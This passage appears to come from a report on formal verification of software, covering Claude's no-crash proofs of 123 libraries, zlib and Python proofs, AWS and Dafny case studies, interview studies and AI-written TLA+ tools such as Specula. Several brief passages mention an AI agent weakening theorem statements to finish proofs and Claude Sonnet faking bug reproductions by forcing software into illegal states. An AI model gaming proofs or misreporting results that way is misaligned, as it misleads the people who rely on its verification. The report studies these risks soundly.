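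Theorem had worked this way before, in a project described in *lf-lean*, where AI models translated code from Rocq to Lean. The company built a tool, rocq-dove, to generate the specifications. It reads the original code and produces a statement that any correct translation must satisfy. The company argues that this lets people oversee many more codebases at once, because they can put their effort into the generator. But a mistake in the generator can affect every specification it produces.

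The people who wrote the harnesses also unknowingly determined how much of each library the proofs would cover. The project has 239 entry points, one for each fuzz test, in 123 libraries, or about two per library. The theorems don't cover functions that no harness calls, or how a function behaves under settings that no harness uses. A harness that exited early on every input would be trivially safe. Similarly, one CBMC harness at AWS contained an assertion that could never run.

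### A single-threaded program on a RISC-V machine

A proof about machine code needs a mathematical description of the machine. The description used here covers a RISC-V processor (RISC-V is an open design for processor instructions), the relevant behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. The program runs in a single thread and is statically linked, so it contains all the library code it needs.

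Because the proofs are about compiled code, the libraries' owners did not have to rewrite anything in a language made for verification, the way AWS's authorization team did when it moved to Dafny. The proofs also don't depend on the compiler being correct. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for working on compiled code in a separate project, and adds that one method then covers programs from many languages and compilers.

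Leip's project concerns x86, the instruction set of most servers and many laptops. He describes it as notably harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Claude's proofs are about the RISC-V versions of these 123 libraries, so most people who use the libraries run a different compiled program. Often this will make little difference, since both versions come from the same source code. But some libraries include hand-written instructions for particular processors, and a proof about the RISC-V version does not cover the instructions written for x86.

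The size limit excludes some bugs too. One of the overflows that AWS fixed in its C library required a list of more than a billion four-byte numbers. A 64 MB input holds only about 16 million, so a harness that filled its list directly from the input could not trigger that overflow.

According to OpenNET, the model leaves out problems caused by interference between threads, code loaded while a program starts or runs, and hardware faults. Leaving out thread interference is a large omission because many programs call these libraries from several threads at once. Someone also has to decide what happens in the model when memory runs out. Priya and her colleagues exposed the faulty buffer check in AWS's library by changing only that assumption.

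### Hundreds of bugs and Claude's fixes

OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could overflow a buffer. It was serious enough to get an entry in the public register of security vulnerabilities. OpenNET says Claude also found logic errors, but does not break down the bugs by type.

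These bugs are evidence that the specifications placed substantial constraints on the code. If the machine model had contained a contradiction, or the conversion had produced statements that were true of any program, Claude could have "proved" the faulty libraries safe without changing them.

Where Claude changed the code, the theorem is about the repaired version, so users don't benefit until the maintainers accept the fix and release it. A no-crash theorem also doesn't show that a fix is correct. The bug in `read_name`, for example, could be fixed by storing the total in a larger variable or by refusing any name of 255 letters. Both fixes satisfy the theorem, but the second makes the library reject files it should read. Someone who knows the file format has to review the change, or at least run the library's ordinary tests on it.

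Anthropic has published the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications it could not prove, and the parts of the trusted code that were not already public. It has also invited others to check the work. EconoTimes does not give the number of failed attempts, so it is hard to calculate a success rate from the 239 successes.

### A library that never crashes and is always wrong

The theorem would still hold if `read_name` always returned an empty name or returned the letters in reverse order, because neither version would crash.

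Six weeks after the proofs, Anthropic published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which studies bugs of this kind. It defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both projects, and three colleagues tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Searching for bugs this way doesn't guarantee that none remain, but it can look for violations of rules that nobody has written down.

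Some fuzz tests check more about the output. A test's author could add an assertion that writing a name out and reading it back gives the same name. The conversion covers failed assertions, so the theorem would then require this for every input, and the always-empty version would fail on any name with letters in it. Cedar's developers tested their Rust code in this way. The reading and writing code could still share a mistake, for example if both reverse the letters. But one extra line from someone who knows the library makes the theorem much stronger, with no extra work for whoever runs the conversion.

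Keles is very optimistic about formal verification and cites this project as a sign of its economic value, but he still gets little confidence from hearing that someone has verified a system. He complains that people use "verified" to mean many different things. For example, a reader could easily take "Claude verified 123 libraries" to mean that the libraries do their jobs correctly, which is a far larger claim than the one Claude proved.

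### zlib and a published standard

The project also included attempts at richer specifications. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows RFC 1950, the 1996 public standard for the zlib format. Data in this format has two header bytes, sometimes an identifier for a shared dictionary, then the compressed data and a four-byte checksum.

The checksum shows what a standard adds. To compute it, a program keeps two running totals of the uncompressed bytes. The first starts at 1 and adds each byte. The second starts at 0 and adds the first total after each step. (Both totals wrap around at 65,521, which doesn't matter for short texts.) For the text "abc", whose letters have the codes 97, 98 and 99, the totals are:

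| Letter | First total | Second total |
|---|---|---|
| a | 98 | 98 |
| b | 196 | 294 |
| c | 295 | 589 |

The checksum of "abc" combines 295 and 589. If damage turns the "c" into a "d", the totals become 296 and 590, and a program that follows the standard has to report an error. A program that skipped the comparison would return "abd" without crashing. It would satisfy the no-crash theorem, but it couldn't be proved to follow the standard.

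People wrote RFC 1950 three decades before Claude used it, but someone or something still had to turn the English into formal definitions, as Microsoft's engineers do when they translate encryption standards into Lean. OpenNET credits Claude with the proof but does not say who or what wrote the definitions. The format of the compressed data itself is specified in a second standard, RFC 1951, which OpenNET does not mention. How much the result covers depends on whether the definitions also included that standard.

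### A Python interpreter with no standard to follow

Python has no such standard. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) explains that Python has a reference manual, but that it gives little detail about unusual cases. In practice, "Python" means the behavior of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code.

Anthropic's project produced an interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust, and a proof that it follows CPython's rules. The proof uses Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Because CPython is a large C program, not a list of rules, the proof relies on a formal description of how Python behaves, and that description could be wrong.

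Division is easy to get wrong. In Python, dividing −7 by 2 with the whole-number operator gives −4 because Python rounds down, while Rust's operator rounds towards zero and gives −3. If the formal description used Rust's rule, an interpreter that returned −3 would be provably correct even though Python returns −4.

To guard against this, the team ran the interpreter and CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the rest, roughly 850 programs, were known edge cases. Because of the proof, the interpreter and the formal description should agree, so testing one also tests the other. AWS's authorization team combined proof and comparison in the same way, but it could compare results on live customer requests, while random programs only test the features that the generator uses.

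Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and had produced 418 bug reports. Around 55 of the bugs let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt its memory. AI wrote the models, proofs and reviews, and the main outside check was the comparison with CPython, which people had written and used for decades.

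### Runtime Verification's argument

Three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) set out what such proofs can and can't establish in *The proof is in the spec*. Both work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification. They were responding to a different project, in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had asked Claude to describe some of Anthropic's own software in Lean and TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes.

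Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news, but they object to treating a checked proof as settling whether the code is correct. A proof checker can't check whether the model matches the program, or whether the theorem states what the program's owners want.

For the first problem, they cite SysMoBench, a test of how well AI models describe real systems in TLA+. Its team asked Claude for a specification of the consensus code in etcd, a database that stores settings for clusters of computers. Claude essentially reproduced the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Specifications by leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code. Microsoft's CCF team had also started from an existing model of Raft, but then corrected it against logs.

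Their example of the second problem is the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. An AI model translated the statement into Lean and added that *x* must be a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, so 3ˣ can never equal 5. Anything follows from an assumption that can never hold, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for finishing proofs has a reason to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

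The first problem is much smaller for the 123 libraries, because the proofs are about the compiled program and not Claude's description of it. The proofs still rely on a model of the machine, but they all share it, so experts can concentrate on checking that one model. Tolmach and Klaus prefer mechanical translation because one correction repairs a whole class of errors. However, a mistake in the machine model could undermine many of the 239 theorems at once.

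Automatic conversion also made it harder for Claude to weaken the statement, provided it could not edit the harness. The requirement is very incomplete, but nearly every library's owner would agree with it, so it is unlikely to be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus's second question therefore matters more for the zlib and Python proofs, which needed much longer definitions.

Runtime Verification has a commercial interest in this argument. If specifications and models are the hard part, customers have a reason to keep paying specialists after AI has made proofs easy to produce. *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes how the company uses tools to translate encryption libraries from Rust into Lean and proves that they match mathematical specifications. Anthropic and Theorem have the opposite incentive, since both gain if customers believe that AI can verify ordinary software. Tolmach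 and Klaus's reasoning is nonetheless right, and the earlier AWS case supports it, because the proofs there failed to reveal the missing milliseconds.

The remaining human work is mostly reading definitions, and people can miss errors there too. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the cryptography company used Claude to verify the mathematics in one of its own papers. The team never caught Claude taking shortcuts that would compromise the verification, but the trusted definitions contained mistakes, some of which made a theorem weaker than the paper's claim. The team found most of these mistakes only after building a tool that made the definitions easier to review, and it recommends building one as early as possible.

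## Who wrote the specifications, what they cost and how their errors were found

The table compares the seven cases. The rows for verified libraries and for Microsoft and MongoDB use the projects with the clearest figures.

| Case | Who wrote the specification | Language | Time to learn | Size | Bugs found in design or code | How specification errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS design models | Engineers who owned the systems | TLA+, PlusCal | 2–3 weeks | About 3,000 lines in six models | 10 | One property left unchecked; no account of how anyone noticed |
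| S3's ShardStore | Specialists, then storage engineers | Rust | Not reported | 450 lines | 14 | Random tests (2 errors) |
| AWS authorization engine | Specialists | Scala, then Dafny | Not reported | 1,100 lines in Scala | None listed | Random tests (13), then live requests (7) |
| Cedar | The language's designers | Dafny, then Lean | 8 days for one newcomer's first feature | 1,673 lines | 25 | Comparison with the Rust code; failed proofs |
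| AWS C Common | A verification engineer and two interns, then the library's developers | C | Not reported | 171 harnesses of about 20 lines each | 83 | Outside researchers moved the proofs to other tools (6) |
| Microsoft and MongoDB | Product engineers, some working with researchers | TLA+ | Not reported | 345 to 795 lines in three models | 6 in CCF, 1 in MongoDB's list merging | Logs from tests; corrections from an engineer who knew the database |
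| Claude's library proofs | Authors of existing fuzz tests | C, converted automatically | None needed | 239 harnesses | Hundreds | None reported for the no-crash statements |

Engineers who own a system usually write its design model, and specialists usually write the specifications that code must be proved against. Published standards and existing tests can supply much of the rest.

There are exceptions. Developers at AWS wrote most of the contracts behind more than 800 proofs of memory safety, and two researchers wrote the Cosmos DB model, which a Microsoft engineer later corrected. The author's job seems to matter less than how much the proof has to cover. For memory safety, a developer only has to specify which inputs are valid. The authorization engine's specification had to give the right answer for every policy and request, and AWS used specialists to write it. They based it on the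 old engine's behaviour rather than on a standard or a test.

Writing the specification rarely took most of the time. The authorization team wrote the first version of its specification in about two months of a four-year project, and the proofs for Cedar's policy-analysis tool took about three times as long as the models. AWS's TLA+ models took little effort partly because the engineers wrote no proofs and did not connect the models to code.

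People found most of the specification errors by comparing the specification with a separate source, such as a running system or an expert's knowledge of that system. Cedar's team also found four design bugs by trying to prove properties of the model itself.

### Fourteen Dafny users

Almost all of this evidence comes from people describing their own projects. Mugnier and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego, instead interviewed 14 Dafny users from several organisations between September 2024 and March 2025. They recruited through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and earlier interviewees. Each interviewee had worked on a Dafny project of more than 500 lines. The researchers stopped recruiting when the last few people mostly repeated what others had said.

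The study's participant table lists four students, four computer scientists, four software engineers and two professors. (The text mentions only two students, which leaves the total two short of 14.) Eight of the 14 had at least ten years' experience.

The researchers distinguish formal-first developers, who had deep expertise in formal methods and applied it to real software, from engineering-first developers, who had a background in ordinary software and took up verification later for a particular project. Those with a formal background called Dafny simple and said they had learned it as they went, while those with an engineering background complained of a steep learning curve. When a proof failed, formal-first developers often wanted to find the underlying cause, but engineering-first developers might prefer a suggested fix so that they could move on.

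In code reviews, formal-first developers concentrate on the specification, while engineering-first developers concentrate on the code that will run, which is usually Java or another language generated from Dafny. Engineers who know a product well may therefore pay the least attention to the specification, although they are often the best people to notice when it describes the wrong behavior.

### Documents, tests and code as sources

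The interviewees derived specifications from documentation, design documents, tests and existing code, and usually had to combine these sources. Documentation was often vague or incomplete. Tests were precise but covered only particular inputs. Code contained details that nobody had documented, such as which error a program returns for invalid input, but one developer found it "extremely time-consuming" to work out the general rule from Java code.

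They also wrote specifications at different stages. Three started with the specification to make sure the design made sense. Two wrote the specification and the code together, so that they could use each to fill gaps in the other. Another two wrote working code first, because a program they could test on real data helped win their colleagues' support.

A specification that closely resembles its code offers little protection, since the author may make the same mistake in both. Many interviewees therefore wrote the specification in a simpler style. In an example from the study, a function adds two numbers, *x* and *y*, but never returns more than a limit, *u*. The specification says to return *x* + *y* if that is no more than *u*, and otherwise *u*. The code works differently:

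1. If *y* is at least *u*, return *u*.
2. Otherwise, if *x* is at least *u* − *y*, return *u*.
3. Otherwise, return *x* + *y*.

With *x* = 70, *y* = 50 and *u* = 100, the specification compares 120 with 100 and returns 100. The code compares 70 with 50 and also returns 100. Mugnier and colleagues say this order saves work because the code can stop early. The order also avoids a sum too large for the code's 64-bit numbers. The specification uses numbers of unlimited size, so its author could ignore both concerns and write a rule that readers can check quickly.

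### Reviews and tests of the specification

Mugnier and colleagues conclude that testing and code review provide rare opportunities to catch errors in a specification, because the verifier won't flag them.

Ten of the 14 used code reviews. Reviewers generally skipped the proofs, which the tool had checked, and one developer reviewed only the parts that the tool assumed without checking, such as contracts for outside libraries. Another recalled a case where someone had changed the code but not its contract. Verified projects are also harder to review, because one change can affect the specification, the proof and the generated code. Three interviewees described their reviews as quite large.

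Six used tests to compare a specification with an existing program or with expected behaviour. One had compared a verified program with the production system on live requests for months and found seven or eight differences that extensive random testing had missed. Tests also caught faults outside the specification. One developer had correctly verified a small routine, but its test failed because the compiler had translated it incorrectly.

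These reports agree with the case studies but are not fully independent of them. Two of the interviewees worked on AWS's encryption software, and the description of testing on live requests closely resembles the account of the authorization engine.

### Thirty practitioners on what is difficult

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who prove that code meets its specification. They excluded one interview because the person lacked relevant experience. Most participants were researchers or doctoral students, and 17 helped develop tools they used, but 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects.

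One participant called getting intent out of the user's head and into a formal statement "the bottleneck". Seven of the 29 said requirements were hard to express formally. Five said it was hard to choose how strong to make a specification, since a weak one may not be worth proving and a strong one may be too hard to prove.

More of them, 12 of the 29, named carrying out the proof as one of the hardest parts. Brugger and colleagues therefore describe specification as the bottleneck in only some cases. They counted the people who raised a subject in a fairly open conversation, so the others didn't necessarily disagree.

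Fifteen found it hard to communicate with people who weren't verification experts. A common remedy was to show them concrete examples and counterexamples. This might also help in checking a specification, because a product's owner can often tell whether a particular result is right without reading the formula behind it.

### How well programmers judge postconditions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people read specifications. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, read short functions with AI-written postconditions. They had to assume that each function was correct and decide whether its postcondition described it correctly. Each programmer saw ten examples drawn from 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition.

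They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 out of 5.

The largest gap came from a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it should return a single 1. The faulty postcondition required both copies of the 1 from the first list, so it rejected the right answer. Of the programmers who saw it, 10% recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

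AI-written explanations did not help overall. Incomplete explanations made people more confident than no explanation did, and less accurate than exact explanations did. The researchers found no evidence that experience with programming or with writing such conditions improved accuracy.

Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five functions each. They often compared the postcondition with the description clause by clause, which worked well when the two had a similar structure. They usually suspected a mistake before they looked for an example that would break the postcondition. They were wrong in seven of the 12 cases where they relied on intuition.

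The main result concerns postconditions that reject at least one right answer. These errors are often easier to catch, because a correct program will fail the test or the proof. A postcondition that accepts wrong answers, such as the one for the 25 percent discount, is more dangerous because incorrect programs can pass too. The study has weaker evidence about these errors. Programmers tended to rate a postcondition as more complete when it could detect more bugs, but the correlation was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Kaufman and colleagues call this an intuitive understanding of completeness, which seems too strong a description for such a weak correlation.

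The functions were also small and unfamiliar, and the AI models that wrote the postconditions were old. An engineer reading a contract for their own system knows the system better but has far more to check.

Other notations can also be hard to read. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) tested people on specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. It concluded that such specifications are not inherently easy to interpret and that formal-methods experts overestimated how easy they were.

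Careful review finds errors. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes 300 programming problems with formal specifications and sample programs. Human reviewers found 21 of the 22 problems with confirmed errors. When the researchers compared review with proving, they found specification errors in 14 problems, but both methods caught the error in only three of them. A team that relies on either method alone could therefore miss many errors. For *AxDafny* (2026), people reviewed 250 AI-drafted specifications, and an AI model flagged 14 that did not match the original problem, all of which the researchers corrected.

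Less evidence exists about how well people write specifications. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports a trial with seven master's students who had used Dafny for six weeks. Each attempted three small tasks with an AI tool and three without it, and they succeeded in 18 of the 21 attempts with the tool. But the researchers supplied tests that would pass only with a correct specification, so the students did not have to decide what the software should do. Engineers specifying a new system are not given such tests.

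### Why more engineers don't write specifications

In June 2020, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol invited 170 leading experts to answer 30 questions for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, and 130 did. One question was about what limits the use of formal methods in industry, and each expert could choose up to 12 of 18 answers.

| Barrier | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
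| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods are poorly integrated into industrial design work | 66.9% |
| The learning curve is steep | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Managers are not aware of formal methods | 57.7% |
| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| Formal methods are too costly, with no perceived immediate benefit | 26.9% |

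The survey records specialists' opinions on what holds engineers back, and engineers might answer differently. It also had no answer option for the difficulty of deciding what software should do, so it can't show how often that difficulty stops a project.

*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (2026) repeats four of these barriers in almost the same words, citing surveys of experts, so its list adds little independent support. Its researchers also asked engineering teams which kinds of tool they would be willing to add to their work, which is a better way to find out what stops them from using such tools.

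Half of the experts thought universities paid too little attention to teaching formal methods, and another 31.5% thought the teaching was sufficient but scattered. Brooker and Desai, writing as employers, similarly complain that universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning, which makes it hard for graduates of top institutions to adopt the tools.

Brooker and Desai say the main barriers to adopting formal methods are the steep learning curve, the need for specialised expertise, and academic tools without user-friendly interfaces. They add that many experienced developers who join AWS have never used deterministic simulation, which runs a distributed system on a single thread so that a test can control every delay and message. Simulation requires no mathematical notation, so unfamiliar syntax can't be the whole reason engineers neglect methods like these.

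Poor tools slow learning. When Dafny rejected the discount method, its error message gave no reason, and an inexperienced user added a hint about the wrong part of the calculation. Someone who already doubts formal verification might well give up at that point.

Fragile proofs, like those that delayed AWS's authorization team, are another barrier. In Mugnier and colleagues' study, three people whose proofs were probably simple had never had this problem, but another spent a month on major restructuring because of it. Twelve of Brugger and colleagues' 29 interviewees said proofs were difficult to maintain, and eight complained that their proofs were unstable. Engineers who only write a design model or a reference model avoid this problem, though they still have to update the model when the system changes.

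Engineers usually need a manager's support to spend time on this work. At AWS, managers eventually set aside time for TLA+ in their annual plans. One of the Dafny users won support by verifying a single important function early and then making it faster, so that managers could see a benefit before the whole system was finished. Six of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees said it was hard to persuade people outside the field that verification was worthwhile.

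### Two accounts of learning TLA+

Newcombe and colleagues reported that learning TLA+ took two to three weeks, which seems to conflict with Brooker and Desai's later statement that many engineers struggled with it. Brooker is an author of both papers, so this is probably not a dispute about what happened.

The early paper covers only engineers who succeeded with TLA+, while the later one includes engineers who tried it after AWS had begun to encourage its use. If 100 engineers tried TLA+, 40 got a useful result within three weeks and the other 60 struggled or gave up, both accounts would be true. Neither paper gives the figures needed to work out the real proportion of engineers who succeed.

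They also describe different achievements. An engineer can find a serious bug with a first model and still need much longer to learn to write the next one without help, or to judge what a model can safely leave out. Two to three weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate for a motivated engineer who already understands the system and wants to check one design. Training a whole department will probably take longer, and some people will probably give up.

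AWS had only dozens of TLA+ projects in more than ten years, according to slides by Schwiderski-Grosche (2023). This limited use is weak evidence that TLA+ is difficult, because many engineers may have had no suitable problem.

### How far to trust the record

People who had worked on the project or helped develop its tools wrote most of the case studies. They chose which bugs to describe and often judged how serious the bugs were. This could make the benefits look larger, but many of them also published awkward details, such as errors in their own models. Those admissions are more credible than a general statement that a method added value.

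The interview studies have a similar weakness. Mugnier and colleagues relied partly on Dafny's maintainers to find participants, and most of Brugger and colleagues' participants developed verification tools. Both teams work on verification and acknowledge that this may have influenced their findings. The participants have good reason to speak well of verification, so their complaints about cost and difficulty are fairly convincing. But the studies include few people who tried a tool and soon abandoned it.

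Companies also have little reason to publish failures. MongoDB's engineers did describe their abandoned attempt to check server logs, and their paper explains the practical difficulties better than most papers about successes do. Many similar attempts may have gone unreported.

The number of errors found in a specification depends heavily on how hard someone looked for them. The authorization team found 20 errors after comparing its specification with the old engine on an enormous number of requests. The faulty buffer condition in AWS C Common remained until outside researchers worked on the proofs. AWS's early TLA+ models have only one known omission, but nobody compared them automatically with the code, so they may well have contained others.

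Companies mostly specified storage, access control, encryption and similar components, where a bug can do serious harm. Of the 29 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, 22 said that how critical the software is was a main reason to use verification, and 11 said verification works only, or best, when the requirements are well defined. The good results may therefore not carry over to software whose requirements keep changing.

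None of the seven cases had a control group, so the closest substitutes are comparisons within a project. At S3, a model exposed a flaw in a fix that experienced reviewers had approved, which is good evidence that the model helped. At MongoDB, tests generated from a model covered far more of the list-merging rules than the handwritten tests did, but only slightly more than random testing, an automatic method that takes less work.

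A company could learn more by giving two teams the same new design and three weeks to check it. One team would write a TLA+ model, and the other would write tests and review the design. Even a few such trials would help show how many of the bugs required a formal specification to find, rather than just three more weeks of an engineer's attention.

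## What the record predicts for specifying AI-written code

Even if AI writes both the code and its proof, people still have to decide what the code should do and check that the specification matches. The figures published from the AWS projects are enough for a rough estimate of how long people would take to write those specifications by hand.

### A million lines of code

Cedar is a good starting point because its Lean model covers most of a finished product. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code has 15,693, a ratio of about 1 to 9.4. At that ratio, a million lines of code would need about 107,000 lines of specification.

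Writing speed can be estimated for three projects. If the 804-line model of S3's network algorithm took two weeks, the rate was about 400 lines a week. The 2,239 lines of models for Cedar's policy-analysis tool took 158 hours, or about 14 lines an hour. The authorization team spent two months writing 1,100 lines of Scala and three person-months testing them. If one person did the writing, writing and testing together took five person-months, or 220 lines per person-month.

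| Pace | Language | All 107,000 lines | Only the most critical 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 network algorithm | PlusCal | 5–6 person-years | 3 person-months |
| Cedar's policy-analysis tool | Lean | 4 person-years | 2.5 person-months |
| Authorization engine, with testing | Scala | 40 person-years | 2 person-years |

(The Lean row assumes 1,800 working hours a year.)

The languages aren't really comparable, because a PlusCal model of a protocol can leave out most of the system around it, while the Lean model of Cedar's authorization engine had to give the right answer for every policy and request. The S3 pace is therefore probably too fast to expect for a specification as complete as Cedar's. The Lean pace does come from a specification that complete, but the people who wrote it were experts working on a language their own team had designed.

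Testing accounts for much of the range. Without it, the estimate based on the authorization team's pace would fall from 40 person-years to 16. But the tests exposed 13 errors, and live requests later exposed seven more, so even 40 person-years leaves out some of the work of getting the specification right.

The ratio is uncertain too. Cedar's team didn't model the parser, and leaving the parser's code out of the count raises the total to about 144,000 lines. ShardStore's reference models are 1% the size of its code. In the same proportions, a million lines of code would need about 10,000 lines of model and another 190,000 lines of code to run the checks.

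The estimate also leaves out the time people need to learn a notation, agree on the requirements and update the specification when the code changes. It assumes that someone can state the requirements precisely, but Brooker doubts this is possible for websites and pricing rules.

A large company could put 40 person-years into specifying a million lines of code once. If AI agents wrote a million lines every month, between 50 and 480 people would have to write specifications full-time to keep up. Specifying only the critical 5% would take between 3 and 24 people, which is manageable, but someone has to choose the right 5%. At Cryspen, most of the reported vulnerabilities were in code that nobody had verified.

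### How much cheaper proof would save

Even 40 person-years is little compared with the effort proofs used to take. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years to prove correct. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

Kleppmann, a distributed-systems researcher, predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream. AI models would write the proofs, and a proof checker would catch their mistakes. People could then stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. He accepts that the challenge will then be writing the specification, but he thinks this is vastly quicker than writing a proof by hand. He regards mistakes in AI translation between English and formal language as a manageable risk.

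Brooker and Desai likewise expected AI assistants to help developers write formal models, as the assistants already did with unit tests. Cook told All Things Distributed in 2026 that specification "is becoming mainstream". All three were AWS staff, and AWS sells tools for this.

The prediction about proofs has held up well, since Claude wrote 180 million lines of them for Anthropic's project in a few weeks. But automating proofs saves only part of the time, because people also did other work. Modelling took about a quarter of the time spent on Cedar's policy-analysis tool, so that work would have gone about four times as fast if the proofs had taken no time. The authorization team spent a third of its four years on testing and validation, so removing everything else would have made that project only three times as fast.

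A proof can also succeed when the specification is wrong. Of the 14 faulty specifications in *AuXSpec*, nine already had a theorem proved about the wrong statement before human reviewers noticed the mistake. Another two had passed human review, and their errors were found only when someone attempted a proof. Making proofs easier to attempt might expose more errors like those two, but people would still have to find errors like the other nine.

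Vague specifications may also do more damage when AI writes the code. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), an interview study, one developer said that an AI model given a weak specification produces weak code, while an experienced engineer would object. The developer also said that reviewing an AI-written implementation took "three to four times as long" as generating it. These are one person's impressions, but they match the experience of the earlier teams, who found gaps in their requirements when someone questioned them.

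### AI-written TLA+ for 48 existing systems

The best measurements of AI-written specifications concern TLA+, and the results have improved quickly. According to Davis's review of *SysMoBench* (2025), the test that Tolmach and Klaus cited, only one of the first four AI models tested wrote a valid specification of etcd's consensus code from a detailed brief. Less than 8% of the actions in that specification matched the code. In 2026, newer models averaged about 46% across all the systems in the test.

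SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* gives an example of an error that still occurred. In ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates clusters of computers, the servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. Each server keeps only the latest vote from each other server. The TLA+ model that Claude Sonnet wrote kept the old votes as well, a common pattern in textbooks. If a server changed its vote, the model held two votes from it instead of one, so any rule that counted votes could give the wrong result.

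The same research group then built a system to catch such errors. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, describe how AI agents specify and check existing software:

1. The agents read the code, comments, documents and bug reports, and write down invariants that the system should satisfy.
2. They write a TLA+ model with enough detail to check those invariants.
3. They add logging to the code, run it, and check that the model allows everything in the logs.
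4. A model checker looks for states that break an invariant.
5. The agents try to reproduce each violation in the real software. If they can't, they look for a mistake in the model or the invariant and correct it.

The log check and the model checker catch opposite mistakes. An agent could make every log pass by writing a model that allows any behavior, but the model checker would find states that break the invariants. If the agent made the model too strict, real logs would fail the log check.

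Specula, using Claude Opus 4.8, found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new. The researchers reported 89 bugs, and developers have so far confirmed 68. The median system took 3.7 hours and cost $57. Microsoft's CCF team, working by hand, spent two engineer-months getting most of its logs to match an existing model.

The developers of a library in the GCC compiler asked for a proposed change to be checked. Specula ran for about six hours and found two bugs, one of them a deadlock at least five years old. People still had to spend an hour and a half confirming the results.

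The repeated checks were essential, because the agents had to repair the model for all 48 systems and the invariants for 36. Nearly half of the violations they tried to reproduce came from mistakes in the specification. For one network system, an agent wrote a rule that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. The model checker kept finding legitimate exceptions, such as a handover after a failure, and the agent needed four revisions to get the rule right.

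On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while Claude Code with the standard TLA+ tools found three. Specula found only ten of the 62 when it used the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. In six cases, Sonnet also produced a false reproduction of a bug by forcing the running software into an illegal state.

Other benchmarks are less favourable. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) reports that every AI model it tested was far better at writing valid TLA+ than correct TLA+, and that correctness fell sharply on harder tasks. Even these scores may be too high. *ALIAS* (2026) points out that the specifications come from public repositories, so AI models may have memorised them in training. Memorisation can't explain most of the bugs Specula found, because they were new.

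Specula shows that AI can now do much of the work of matching a model to code, which took up most of the effort at CCF. Deciding what a system should do is another matter. The agents inferred that mainly from what people had already written:

| Source the agents cited | Share of invariants |
|---|---|
| Code and comments | 87% |
| Bug reports, proposed changes and security notices | 74% |
| Earlier fixes, revision history and tests | 43% |
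| Documentation and research literature | 20% |

(An invariant can have more than one source.)

Revision history can help an agent tell a deliberate design choice from a bug. In standard Raft, an entry counts as committed only when a majority of servers have it on disk. MongoDB has an option to count it once a majority have it in memory, which is faster but less safe. Specula found this decision in the revision history and wrote a weaker invariant. An agent working only from the textbook rule might have reported the choice as a bug. Newly written code has no such history, so an agent would have to get the same information from whoever asked for the software.

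### Kiro and the two meanings of "remove"

AWS's programming tool Kiro tries to get that information by asking questions. The user describes a program, and an AI agent drafts requirements in structured English, then a design and a list of tasks, before writing any code. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes an optional step that translates the requirements into formal logic, which the user never sees, and looks for problems.

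In one example, a website lets owners delete a property from their account, and the draft requirement is that the site shall "remove" the record. Kiro has an AI model translate the sentence several times, and a solver groups the translations that are logically equivalent. If almost all of them agree, Kiro uses the most common one. If they fall into a few groups, Kiro finds a situation in which the two largest differ and turns it into a question, such as whether the site should delete the record completely or hide it from users and keep it for audits. If the translations vary too much, Kiro rejects them all, and someone has to reword the requirement.

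A question like this could settle Lahiri's example of removing duplicates, since users would only have to choose between two short lists. They also wouldn't have to judge a formula, which the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study did badly.

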